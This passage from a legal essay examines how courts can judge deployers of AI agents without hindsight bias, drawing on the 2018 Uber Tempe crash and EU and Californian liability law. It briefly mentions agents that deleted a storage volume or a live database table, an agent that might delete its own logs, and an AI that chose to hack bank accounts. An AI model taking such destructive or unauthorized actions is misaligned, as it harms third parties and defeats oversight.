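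In the third row, the accident itself is evidence of carelessness. The legal doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") allows a jury to infer negligence from a type of accident that ordinarily happens only when somebody has been careless. Wittlin's example is a sponge that surgeons leave inside a patient. A heart attack after surgery may be a worse injury, but it is weaker evidence of negligence because it also happens to the patients of careful surgeons. Similarly, one wrongly closed account is weaker evidence than the agent closing every account opened in March, which would be closer to the sponge.

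A real court won't have the figures in the table, as Wittlin accepts. It would first have to decide which deployers to count, and the share of careless ones may be quite different among banks, small firms and all users of AI agents. Scholars also disagree about the starting point. The judge Richard Posner and the law professor Edward Cheng think a civil court should start from even odds, so that neither side has an advantage. With the figures in the first row, this would raise the chance of carelessness after a harm to 83%. Wittlin prefers to start from how common carelessness is, which seems better if the aim is to find the truth. A juror who starts from even odds, assuming that half of the firms that get sued were careless, would also count the harm twice, because firms get sued only after harm has occurred.

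### The case for shutting outcomes out

American courts often exclude evidence of outcomes. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer had shot a driver who reached into his coat, and a search found no weapon. A majority of the federal appeals court held that the jury should not hear that the man was unarmed, because the officer had not known it. The dissenting judges thought this fact could help the jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer.

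The dissenters' logic seems right. The officer said that the driver moved quickly, as if to reach for a weapon, and an unarmed man is less likely to move like that. The jury could therefore use the later discovery that the driver was unarmed to work out what the officer saw at the time, which is a legitimate question even under a strict no-hindsight standard. Similarly, if a deployer's manager testifies that the agent's early results gave no sign of trouble, the number of later mistakes is evidence about whether that is true.

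In other cases the outcome is no evidence of anything in dispute. Peters describes an experiment by Baron and Hershey in which people read about a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. Those told that the patient had died thought worse of the surgeon's decision to operate than those told that the patient had survived. Everyone knew the risk, so the death gave them no new information about it. Wittlin makes the same point about a man who bets his children's money on roulette. The odds are public, so the bet is equally imprudent whether he wins or loses. Once a court knows the payments firm's error rate and the cost of checking, the customers' losses are no evidence of how much risk was acceptable.

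Economists such as Posner have argued that much of what psychologists call hindsight bias is rational updating of the kind in the table. Pelled (2023), in *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, accepts for the sake of argument that courts update perfectly and still concludes that they should usually ignore the outcome, because of its effect on incentives. If a court's estimate of a firm's care is right on average, adding the accident to the evidence lowers the estimate, and firms that were careful but unlucky look worse than they were.

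In the example with 1,000 deployers, a court that found carelessness in every case because the odds favored it 5 to 4 would be wrong about 8 of the 18 firms. Having been careful would not help a firm in court unless the firm could prove it.

Pelled allows exceptions where the outcome could help or hurt the defendant, and where firms would otherwise have too little reason to comply. The first exception rarely applies to the harm in a negligence case, because nobody sues over an accident that did not happen. It may apply to the payments firm's overall error rate, which could turn out to be better or worse than predicted.

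Peters gives some reason to think the second exception is common. One study in New York found one malpractice claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries. A customer who lost $400 to a frozen account is particularly unlikely to sue alone. If most victims never sue, careless firms pay for only a fraction of the harm they cause, and a court that leans against defendants partly makes up for this. But this correction is crude, because careful firms get sued too.

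Wittlin would let juries hear about outcomes more often and try to control the bias. Peters reports one encouraging result, from a 1998 study by Stallard and Worthington. Knowing the outcome raised findings of negligence from 29% to 57%, but the figure was only 37% when the defence lawyer asked jurors in a closing speech not to second-guess the defendants. The judge's warning in the flooded bakery experiment had no such effect, so it may matter who gives the warning and how.

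### Evidence of care and evidence of risk

A bad outcome can suggest that a deployer took too little care, or that the deployment was riskier than it looked. It adds less to the case for carelessness when better evidence of the firm's precautions is available. Wittlin compares it to an eyewitness's account of a road accident, which adds little if there is a video. Suppose the payments firm has dated test results, a signed launch decision and records of its staff reading complaints, and these leave only a 1% chance that it was careless. A harm that is five times as likely if the firm was careless than if it was careful raises this to about 5%. Without those records, the court would have started from 20% and ended at 56%.

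A bad outcome can therefore prompt a defendant to produce its evidence. Wittlin calls this "smoking out" the better evidence, and thinks it was the original purpose of *res ipsa loquitur*, which dates from a time when injured people had no way to get a defendant's records. Rivers used similar reasoning when he accepted Moffatt's figure for the fare because the airline was best placed to supply another. He could have applied the same reasoning to testing. His finding of carelessness would then have had a sound basis, because the chatbot had given a wrong answer that a simple check would have caught, and the airline, the only party that knew whether anyone had checked, gave no evidence about it.

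The second conclusion, about risk, holds even if the firm's precautions are fully on record. Suppose the firm's managers thought there was a one in ten chance that the agent's error rate was 2% and a nine in ten chance that it was 0.5%. An auditor picks one closure at random and finds that it was a mistake. A mistake is four times as likely at the higher rate, so the chance that the rate is 2% rises from 10% to 31%, and the expected rate rises from 0.65% to 0.96%. That is above the 0.75% at which checking every closure pays for itself, so the firm should probably start checking, or at least immediately audit more closures. A claimant's own closure is weaker evidence about the error rate, because claimants sue when the agent gets their accounts wrong and so are not a random sample.

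Learning that a deployment was risky doesn't show that the firm should have known it was. Wittlin sets out two steps for inferring carelessness from a bad outcome. The outcome must suggest that the firm misjudged the risk, and the error must suggest that the firm's estimate was unreasonable. In *Roe v Minister of Health*, the two men's paralysis proved that storing ampoules in phenol was dangerous, but not that Dr Graham should have known it. The second step is much easier if the firm had its own measurements and won't disclose them, since the outcome is then a clue to what the firm already knew.

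### Repeating an agent's run

Everything in the table depends on how often harm follows from a careful deployment, and for most accidents a court can only guess at that rate. Nobody could return the barge *Anna C* to its pier and count how often it broke loose. In the Gotovina case, judges had to infer the accuracy of the guns from witnesses who disagreed. Because an AI agent is software, an expert can rerun it a thousand times from the same position and count how often the harm occurs, provided the deployer has preserved the model version, the instructions and the data the agent was working from.

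Suppose the expert does this for the customer whose account the agent closed after she logged in from Lisbon. If the agent closes her account in 900 of 1,000 runs, a single test before launch on a customer like her would have had a 90% chance of revealing the fault. If the agent closes it in only 3 of 1,000 runs, 100 tests on customers exactly like her would have missed the fault about 74% of the time. The same wrongful closure is strong evidence of inadequate testing in the first case and weak evidence in the second.

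Repeated runs can also help establish causation. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which measures how well AI systems diagnose other agents' failures, resets the environment to its exact state just before a chosen step and substitutes a different action. The agent then continues on its own, and the score is the fraction of several runs that succeed. An expert could adapt this by giving the agent the support desk's note about the customer's move. If the agent closes her account in 90 of 100 runs without the note and in 4 of 100 with it, she would very probably have kept her account had the firm connected the two systems.

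Experiments suggest that a single run is poor evidence, whether it succeeds or fails. In *Repair or Resample*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 200 web tasks to three systems in which several AI agents work together, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. When they restarted each failed run from the beginning, the same failure came back 68% of the time, but it came back in all three attempts in only 41% of cases. They also repeated 54 successful runs, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed.

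These tasks were hard for the systems, so many of the first successes were probably lucky, and the rates would not carry over to a routine job such as reviewing accounts. But a firm that tries its agent once on each test account and counts the passes may still be relying on luck, and even 20 passes in a row on one account are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

### What a repeated run can't establish

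The model may have changed since the firm deployed it. Many deployers rent access to a model that runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can update or withdraw it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, warns that such models drift and that running a prompt again next month is "a new experiment". As with the mammogram software, tests of a later version are weak evidence about the version the firm deployed.

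Randomness causes a different problem, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models vary even when users set the randomness to zero, partly because the result depends on how many requests the computer processes together. This variation makes an exact repeat impossible, but it lets an expert measure a failure rate. A model on a private computer repeats itself exactly if its random seed, the number that determines its random choices, is fixed. It would close the Lisbon customer's account every time or never, so the expert would have to vary the seed to learn how likely the closure was.

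Records that allow exact replay raise a similar difficulty. The method in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores every reply from the model and reuses them during replay instead of calling the model again. This is excellent for establishing what happened on the day. But every replay gives the same result, so a lawyer who presented a thousand replays of one failure as a 100% failure rate would mislead the court.

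The agent's surroundings are harder to preserve than the model. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) lists what an experimenter should specify, including the model, the prompt, the definitions of the agent's tools and the state of the environment. It distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent consults its sources again, from a controlled replay, in which it consults a frozen copy. Live sources can change between runs. In one of Luan and colleagues' repeats, Wikipedia answered the original request but rejected the later one with an error. A frozen copy avoids this problem unless the agent requests information that it did not request the first time, which the copy will not contain. For example, the payments firm's agent might look for a record on its second run that the firm has since overwritten.

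Luan and colleagues reproduced the original failure more often when they combined the two methods. They fed the agents the recorded replies up to the step where the run had gone wrong, then let them continue live. The failure came back 81% of the time instead of 68%. A court could use this method to repeat the disputed decision without repeating everything that led up to it.

Even perfect reruns of the claimant's case measure the agent's failure rate only on that account. Suppose an agent serving 10,000 customers always wrongly closes the accounts of the same 100 and is right about the rest. Rerunning any claimant's case gives a failure rate of 100%, while the rate across the deployment is 1%. The Hand formula uses the deployment-wide rate to determine whether the firm should have checked every closure. The 100% rate shows that a cheap test would have caught the fault, but only if the firm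 had a reason to include such a customer in its tests.

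## Uber's test car in Tempe: what was known before the crash

Rerunning an agent can show how often it fails, but finding out what its deployer knew when deploying it requires records from before the harm. An unusually full set of such records became public after a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, examined the car's logs, its cameras and Uber's files. It published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

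Uber's Advanced Technologies Group built the driving software and ran the cars, so Uber was both developer and deployer. It knew more about its system than most deployers will know about theirs.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue at night, more than 100 metres from the nearest crossing. The software was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, at 44 mph. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone at the wheel. The NTSB used the logs to reconstruct how the software interpreted Herzberg as the car approached.

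| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
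| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian, but it never did.

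The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay also gave the driver time to take over, though no alarm sounded when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely without exceeding its limit of 0.71 g, about three quarters of the car's maximum braking on that road. It no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently with 0.2 seconds left. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By rough arithmetic, braking at 0.71 g from the start of the delay would have about halved that speed, but only if the brakes had taken hold almost at once, which Uber's settings did not allow.

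The Volvo came with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

That left Vasquez, whom a camera recorded looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show. According to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone while the show played on the passenger seat. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision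 among the contributing factors.

### Charges against the driver, none against Uber

Prosecutors in Tempe's county had a possible conflict of interest, so the attorney of Yavapai County, Sheila Sullivan Polk, reviewed the case against Uber. In a letter of 4 March 2019, she found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", according to Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year's self-driving car death*. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in Wamsley's (2019) *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, warned that the letter did not exonerate Uber and said little about civil liability. Polk wrote the letter eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's management.

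Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for a lighter sentence, arguing that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee.

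Herzberg's family settled with Uber soon after the crash, so no civil court decided whether the company had been careless. At a trial for damages, federal law would have barred the NTSB's report from evidence, and the family's lawyers would have had to prove the facts in it from Uber's records and witnesses.

### Four questions for an inquiry without hindsight

A court that wanted to judge Uber without hindsight would have to answer four questions:

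1. Which decision is it judging, and on what date did Uber make it?
2. What did Uber know on that date?
3. What else could Uber have learned by then at reasonable cost?
4. On that basis, was the decision reasonable?

Unlike a court, the NTSB did not need to sort its findings by date. Its job is to prevent future crashes, and a fact discovered in 2019 is as useful for that as one from 2017.

### Which decision, and on what date

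In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, Uber's managers made no decisions, the software worked as its designers intended, and Vasquez, the one person who could have prevented the collision, was looking down. A court that judged only those seconds would blame Vasquez and not consider Uber's conduct. If it started in autumn 2017, it would see that managers chose to rely on a single driver, and it would treat a distracted driver as a risk they should have planned for.

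The US Supreme Court rejected the narrow view in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), a case about a police shooting. In April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes started to drive away, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill, and two seconds later he began firing, killing Barnes. The lower courts followed a rule that they could consider only whether the officer was in danger at the moment he fired. Felix was clinging to a moving car, so he won. One appeal judge applied the rule but wrote that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he could have considered the whole encounter.

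The justices held unanimously that a court can't judge such a case with "chronological blinders" on. They said the moment of the shooting will often matter most, but earlier events can change how a reasonable officer would have understood it, in favour of either side. The ruling extends the inquiry only to earlier events, because courts must still consider the facts as the officer knew them at the time.

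*Barnes* concerns the constitutional limits on police force and doesn't govern negligence claims against companies. It also left open the question closest to Uber's case, whether creating the danger himself counts against an officer, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the doorsill. Uber had made one person the last safeguard. Negligence courts can deal with a self-created danger more easily because a claimant can sue over the earlier decision itself, such as leaving the barge *Anna C* unattended.

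The case for looking further back is stronger when judging a deployer than when judging a police officer. Felix had seconds to decide, while Uber had about five months between cutting the crew to one and the crash. Uber could have changed its mind at any point in those months, and it did stop testing in every city the day after the crash. A deployer that keeps an AI agent running likewise repeats its decision to deploy, usually with more information each time.

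But if every day counts as a new decision, claimants can use hindsight to pick the day when the evidence looked worst. A court can limit this by focusing on events that would have made a careful company reconsider, such as the removal of a safeguard, a new software version or a warning from staff. For Uber, those events would be the removal of the second operator in September and October 2017 and a manager's written warning to executives on 13 March 2018.

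### What Uber knew

Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed the head of the self-driving unit, its vice-president for software and five other executives and lawyers five days before the crash, according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operators or the technology. Sherman's *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (2018) reports that he said a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that the cars were hitting things every 15,000 miles. He also said that drivers had to take control every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he proposed putting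 a second person back in each car.

The records Uber gave the NTSB list 37 crashes and incidents under software control between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. Miller's description of February implies a much higher rate, about 14 in that month, but his count may include accidents that happened while people were driving. A court would need the details of each accident in both counts before it could rely on either.

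Most of the other important facts are easier to date:

| Fact | Did Uber know before the crash? |
|---|---|
| The software did not expect people to cross away from crossings | Yes, Uber designed it |
| People did cross away from crossings on test routes | Yes, its drivers met them and trained for them |
| The Volvo's own emergency braking was off | Yes |
| Some drivers used phones at the wheel | Yes, it caught 18 between April 2017 and February 2018 |
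| Uber had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager | Yes |
| Vasquez was streaming a show that night | No |
| The Volvo's braking would probably have prevented the crash | No, Volvo ran its simulations afterwards, and the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 |
| Improved software would have braked in time | No, Uber tested this with a version from September 2018 |

Uber's knowledge about pedestrians was split between departments. Its trainers used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for people who step into the road away from a crossing, while its engineers were deploying software that did not account for them. The company as a whole had both pieces of information, much as the US military reportedly had the correct information about the school at Minab.

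Some of the harshest judgements of Uber came after the crash and deserve less weight than Miller's email, which he wrote before it. In a statement attached to the NTSB's report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg called the sequence of events "predictable except for the exact time and place". Vasquez's lawyer said the crash was "not a question of if but when".

### What Uber could have found out

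Uber's easiest option was to watch its own recordings. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. The true number of drivers using phones was therefore probably well above 18. Watching ten minutes of video a month for each of Uber's 254 drivers in Tempe would have taken about 42 hours, or one person's working week.

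A reviewer might not have caught Vasquez, who had a clean record at Uber and had received a performance award. But reviewing the recordings would have shown how often drivers in general looked away, which Uber needed to know when it decided to rely on one person. Under the rule the Nuremberg judges applied to generals who left reports unread, Uber would be responsible for knowing what its cameras had recorded.

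Uber could also have learned from published research that people who supervise a reliable machine stop watching it closely. Psychologists had been finding this since at least the 1990s and call it automation complacency. People become more likely to miss failures as failures become rarer. In 2017, the NTSB named overreliance on automation among the causes of a fatal Tesla crash in Florida.

Uber couldn't easily have learned how often its cars would kill someone. The fleet had driven the 11.2-mile test loop about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. Even if the software had been in control throughout, that many miles without a death would be consistent with a true rate as high as one death every 190,000 miles, while ordinary American traffic kills about one person every 90 million miles. The uneventful loops therefore provided almost no evidence that the cars were safe. Emergencies that drivers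 had caught in time would have been better evidence because they were far more common than deaths, and drivers were already recording each takeover on a tablet in the car.

It is harder to say whether Uber should have found a way to keep the Volvo's braking switched on. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would take priority. This shows that a solution existed, but not that a careful company would have found it by October 2017. American federal courts don't let claimants use a repair made after an accident to prove carelessness, though claimants may use it to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. It would be more useful to know whether anyone at Uber had asked Volvo about a fix earlier, and what it would have cost.

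### Whether Uber's decisions were reasonable

Uber cut the crew from two people to one because the second person's main task had been to make notes on a laptop, and the new tablet made note-taking simple enough for the driver to do. The smaller crews also let Uber run more cars. But the second person had helped watch the road, and the remaining driver now had to look away from it to use the tablet.

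The Hand formula gives a rough estimate of what a second person in the car was worth. On the night of the crash, a loop took about 24 minutes, at an average of about 29 mph. If a second person cost $30 an hour, that is a little over $1 a mile. Counting a death at $10 million, close to the figure US transport officials used at the time, a second person was worth paying for if they prevented one death in about 9.5 million miles. If drivers had to take over every two miles, the middle of Miller's range, they would do so nearly five million times in that distance. In those takeovers, a lone driver would probably miss at least one fatal emergency that a second person would have caught.

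This calculation depends on Miller's figure, which comes from a March 2018 email in which Miller argued for change. If Uber's takeover logs showed a similar rate in October 2017, removing the second person was probably careless from the start. If the cars had been going 100 miles between takeovers, the case against Uber would be much less clear.

Uber's position was worse by 13 March, after Miller's email. A court should be a little wary of the email, since it became famous only because of the crash, and a unit with over 1,000 staff presumably produces many alarming emails. But this one came from a manager who worked in testing, went to the people in charge and contained figures they could check. It also proposed putting a second person back in each car, as Uber had done until a few months earlier. Five days is a short time to investigate, but it was long enough to do that, or to keep the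 cars in the garage while someone checked the figures. If Miller's figures were even roughly right, carrying on unchanged was careless.

Not having a safety plan made that outcome more likely. Uber's head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management, so nobody had the specific job of weighing the cost of a second person against the risk. Arizona required no permit for test cars with a person inside, so no regulator had asked Uber to weigh them either.

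Even then, Herzberg's family would have had to prove that a second person in the car would have saved her, and that person might have been looking at a laptop instead of the road.

### An agent with write access to a live database

Suppose a company gives a language-model agent write access to its live database, so that the agent can change and delete records. One night the agent deletes a table that other businesses depend on, much as the coding agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume, and those businesses sue. The company can answer the four questions only if it has kept the right records:

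| Question | Records that would answer it | Nearest equivalent in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision, and when? | A dated log of every change to the agent's permissions, model version and approval rules, with the name of whoever approved it | The switch to one operator |
| What did the company know? | Incidents and near misses, including commands that staff blocked or reversed; staff warnings and who received them; the developer's fault notices | Uber's incident list, the phone violations, Miller's email |
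| What could it have learned? | The agent's full command log; results of repeated trial runs on a copy of the database; tests that staff proposed and managers rejected, with the cost | The driver videos and takeover records |
| Was the decision reasonable? | The launch decision and each later review, with the estimated risk, the precautions considered and their prices | The safety plan Uber did not have |

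Companies could easily neglect the permissions log, because an agent's access may grow in small steps. Engineers might begin by approving every command, then let the agent make small changes alone, and eventually stop checking. They might also switch off the database's protection against deletion because it keeps interrupting the agent, as Uber switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Each step removes a safeguard, so a court could fairly ask what the company knew when it took that step.

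A short calculation written down before deployment would greatly help the company's defence. Suppose the agent issues 20,000 commands a year, 50 of them deletions, and having an engineer approve a command costs $2. The company estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disastrous deletion that would lose it $500,000, so the expected annual loss is $500. Approving every command would cost $40,000 a year, far more than the expected loss, but approving only the deletions would cost $100 and be worthwhile. The company would therefore have trouble justifying a decision to let the agent delete tables without approval.

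An approval step also needs its own records, because an engineer who approves hundreds of harmless commands a day is in much the same position as Vasquez. The log should include how long each approval took. The company could also occasionally add an obviously destructive command to the queue, aimed at a copy of the database, and record whether the engineer stops it. Uber never ran a comparable test of its drivers' attention, although it had the cameras to do so.

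The company should store all these records where the agent has no write access. Otherwise an agent that can delete the database may also be able to delete the log of what it did.

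## Laws that already fix what counts as knowable

To decide which records to keep, a deployer has to know whose knowledge will count in court, as of what date, and which side must prove it. In negligence, judges mostly decide these questions case by case. Legislators in the European Union, California and Colorado have now put some of the answers into law, and in July 2026 a British panel set out how it expects English judges to decide.

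### The EU directive on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and covers products that first reach the market or come into use after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by a defective product, even if they were careful. Hindsight can still affect the result, because a judge has to decide how safe people could expect the product to be and whether anyone could have discovered the defect.

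Software counts as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and in the preamble the European Union treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Individuals, but not companies, can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. They can't claim for financial loss alone or for discrimination. The payments firm's customers, who missed rent and ran up late fees, would therefore have no claim, and neither would PocketOS.

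Suppose instead that a home-care company uses an AI agent to schedule its clients' medicines. The agent treats a changed prescription as an additional one, so a client takes both and ends up in hospital. The directive covers her injury.

### The date at which judges measure safety

A product is defective under Article 7 if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The judge considers what the public at large may expect, given the product's reasonably foreseeable uses, any ability it has to keep learning, and the relevant date. That date is normally when the product went on the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, it is when that control ends. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates.

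Many AI agents run on the developer's own computers, where the developer can change them at any time. A power drill sold in January 2027 has to meet the expectations of that month, while the medicine agent, launched at the same time, would probably have to meet the expectations of the day the client took the double dose. The knitting employers won *Baker v Quantum Clothing* because the court held them to the noise standards of their time, but a developer that can still update its agent probably can't rely on the standards that applied at launch.

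Article 7 does rule out one kind of hindsight, because a product isn't defective for the "sole reason" that a better one, including an update, exists or comes out later. So the client can't win merely by showing that the developer's 2029 version reads prescriptions correctly. She can still use that version as supporting evidence, for instance alongside pharmacy guidance that someone should confirm every change of dose.

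According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, so a developer gains little by arguing that it didn't expect what its agent did. Listing every conceivable fault in the instructions doesn't remove liability either, because a warning doesn't by itself make a defective product safe.

Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. If an AI system changes substantially through its own continuous learning, the directive treats it as a new product from the day of the change, and the ten years start again.

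### The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect

Article 11 exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". This is the closest the directive comes to a no-hindsight standard, but it is much harder to meet than the test in negligence, because the relevant knowledge is the most advanced that was accessible, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. Dr Graham won *Roe v Minister of Health* in negligence, but a manufacturer using this defence on the same facts would probably have lost, because analytical chemists already knew of the dye that reveals such leaks.

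The defence also makes no allowance for the cost of testing. Suppose testing the medicine agent on changed prescriptions would have cost €50,000, and the developer reasonably expected it to prevent only €10,000 of harm. Skipping the test was not careless under the Hand formula, but the developer still has to pay under Article 11, because the test would have revealed the defect and the defect was therefore discoverable.

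How far the defence protects software developers depends on the meaning of "could be discovered". On one reading, a defect was discoverable if any technically possible test would have exposed it. Almost every software fault would count, because someone could have entered the inputs that triggered it. On a narrower reading, existing knowledge must have given a tester some reason to try those inputs. The wider reading fits a law that doesn't depend on fault, but it would leave developers almost no defence. The narrower one would still help a developer whose agent failed in a way that no researcher had described.

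Judges will also have to decide the date at which to assess what was knowable. Article 11 refers to the state of knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Suppose the developer launches the medicine agent in 2027, researchers first describe the prescription fault in 2028, and the client takes the double dose in 2029. The developer could argue that "or" lets it choose 2027, and win. The preamble refers only to the period of control, and on that reading the developer loses, because it had a year to learn of the fault and fix it. The second reading seems better, because the law excuses undiscoverable defects on the ground that nobody could have acted on them.

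Article 11 contains a separate defence for defects that arose after the product went on the market. A developer can't use it if the defect came from software, an update, or a missing safety update within its control. So if a 2028 update caused the misreading, the developer can't defend itself by arguing that the agent was sound at launch. The restriction applies only to this defence, so the developer could still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the fault.

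Member states don't have to offer the scientific-knowledge defence. Those whose law already makes companies liable for undiscoverable defects may keep that rule if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Any state may also introduce such a rule for a specific category of product, if it can show that the rule is proportionate and in the public interest. A government could try this for AI agents.

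### Presumptions that help claimants

The client starts with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must then presume that the agent was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
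- The agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. An agent that lacks legally required logging falls into this group.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.

The court must also presume causation if the harm is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

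The disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that never kept any has nothing to disclose. The Nuremberg judges dealt with a similar problem when they refused to let a general use his own failure to obtain reports as a defense. The directive solves the problem only where another law required the company to keep logs, though a client without logs would have a good argument that proof was excessively difficult.

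In a negligence claim, the client must prove that the developer should have known about the defect. Under the directive, once she proves the defect and the harm, the developer must prove that nobody could have known about the defect. If the evidence is evenly balanced or missing, the developer loses on that point.

### When a deployer counts as a manufacturer

The home-care company usually won't be liable under the directive, because it bought the agent from somebody else and used it as intended. The client's claim against it therefore depends on national contract and negligence law, which the directive leaves in place. The EU had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but Mishcon de Reya notes that the EU dropped the proposal.

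A deployer becomes a manufacturer if it builds the product for its own use. Uber wrote the driving software it tested in Tempe, so it would have counted as a manufacturer under these rules. A company also becomes a manufacturer if it presents itself as the maker by putting its own name or trademark on a product. A home-care company that offered the agent to clients as its own invention would take on the developer's liability.

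Deployers are more likely to become manufacturers by accident, by substantially modifying the product. Where product safety law has a rule for what counts as substantial, that rule applies. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment didn't foresee, and must also change the hazard or raise the risk. If the developer sold the agent only to send reminders, and the home-care company connected it to a pill dispenser, that would very likely qualify, but rewording the reminders would not.

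If the developer authorised the connection, the change was within the developer's control, so the company doesn't become a manufacturer by this route. A company that does become one can still escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it hadn't affected. Otherwise, taking reasonable care is no longer enough, and the company must prove that the defect was undiscoverable. Connecting an agent to new tools is therefore a legal decision as well as a technical one, and companies should record who made it and whether the developer agreed.

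### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known as AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It otherwise leaves negligence law in place.

The section preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability and evidence that another person or organisation was partly at fault. The version introduced in January 2025, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), contained the ban without these exceptions. Senators added clarifying amendments that September, according to a legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). Without the exceptions, a defendant might have struggled to explain what the system did, because nearly any account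 of an unforeseeable AI failure involves the AI doing something nobody told it to do.

Under the ban, the payments firm can't defend itself by saying that the agent, not the firm, decided to close the accounts. It can still argue that the mistakes came from another bank's data feed, that nobody had encountered the problem before, and that no reasonable test would have found it. Both arguments describe an agent acting on its own, but only the second is about what the firm could have known. The ban probably matters most where a defendant argues that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation, as a criminal's decision sometimes does.

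Judges can stop lawyers from making the banned argument more easily than they can stop jurors from being swayed by it. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, people blamed a user much less when an AI system had chosen by itself to hack bank accounts. A Californian deployer could invite the same reaction by presenting the agent's choice of method as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. The judge would need to tell jurors that the surprising method matters only if a reasonable deployer wouldn't have expected harm of that kind.

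The section's wording is slightly untidy. It lists foreseeability evidence under "affirmative defense", a term for defences that the defendant has to prove, but in an ordinary negligence case the claimant must prove that the harm was foreseeable. Since the section only preserves what defendants could already do, the claimant presumably still has that burden. A Californian deployer is also still judged by what it knew or should have known when it acted.

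### Colorado's abandoned duty of care

In 2024, Colorado enacted a foreseeability standard for deployers of AI, but dropped it before it took effect. The law required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination", according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. It covered important decisions such as hiring. Suppose a lender's agent turns down applicants with short address histories, most of whom are recent immigrants. If the lender knew of this pattern or could reasonably have foreseen it, the law would have required the lender to use reasonable care to prevent it.

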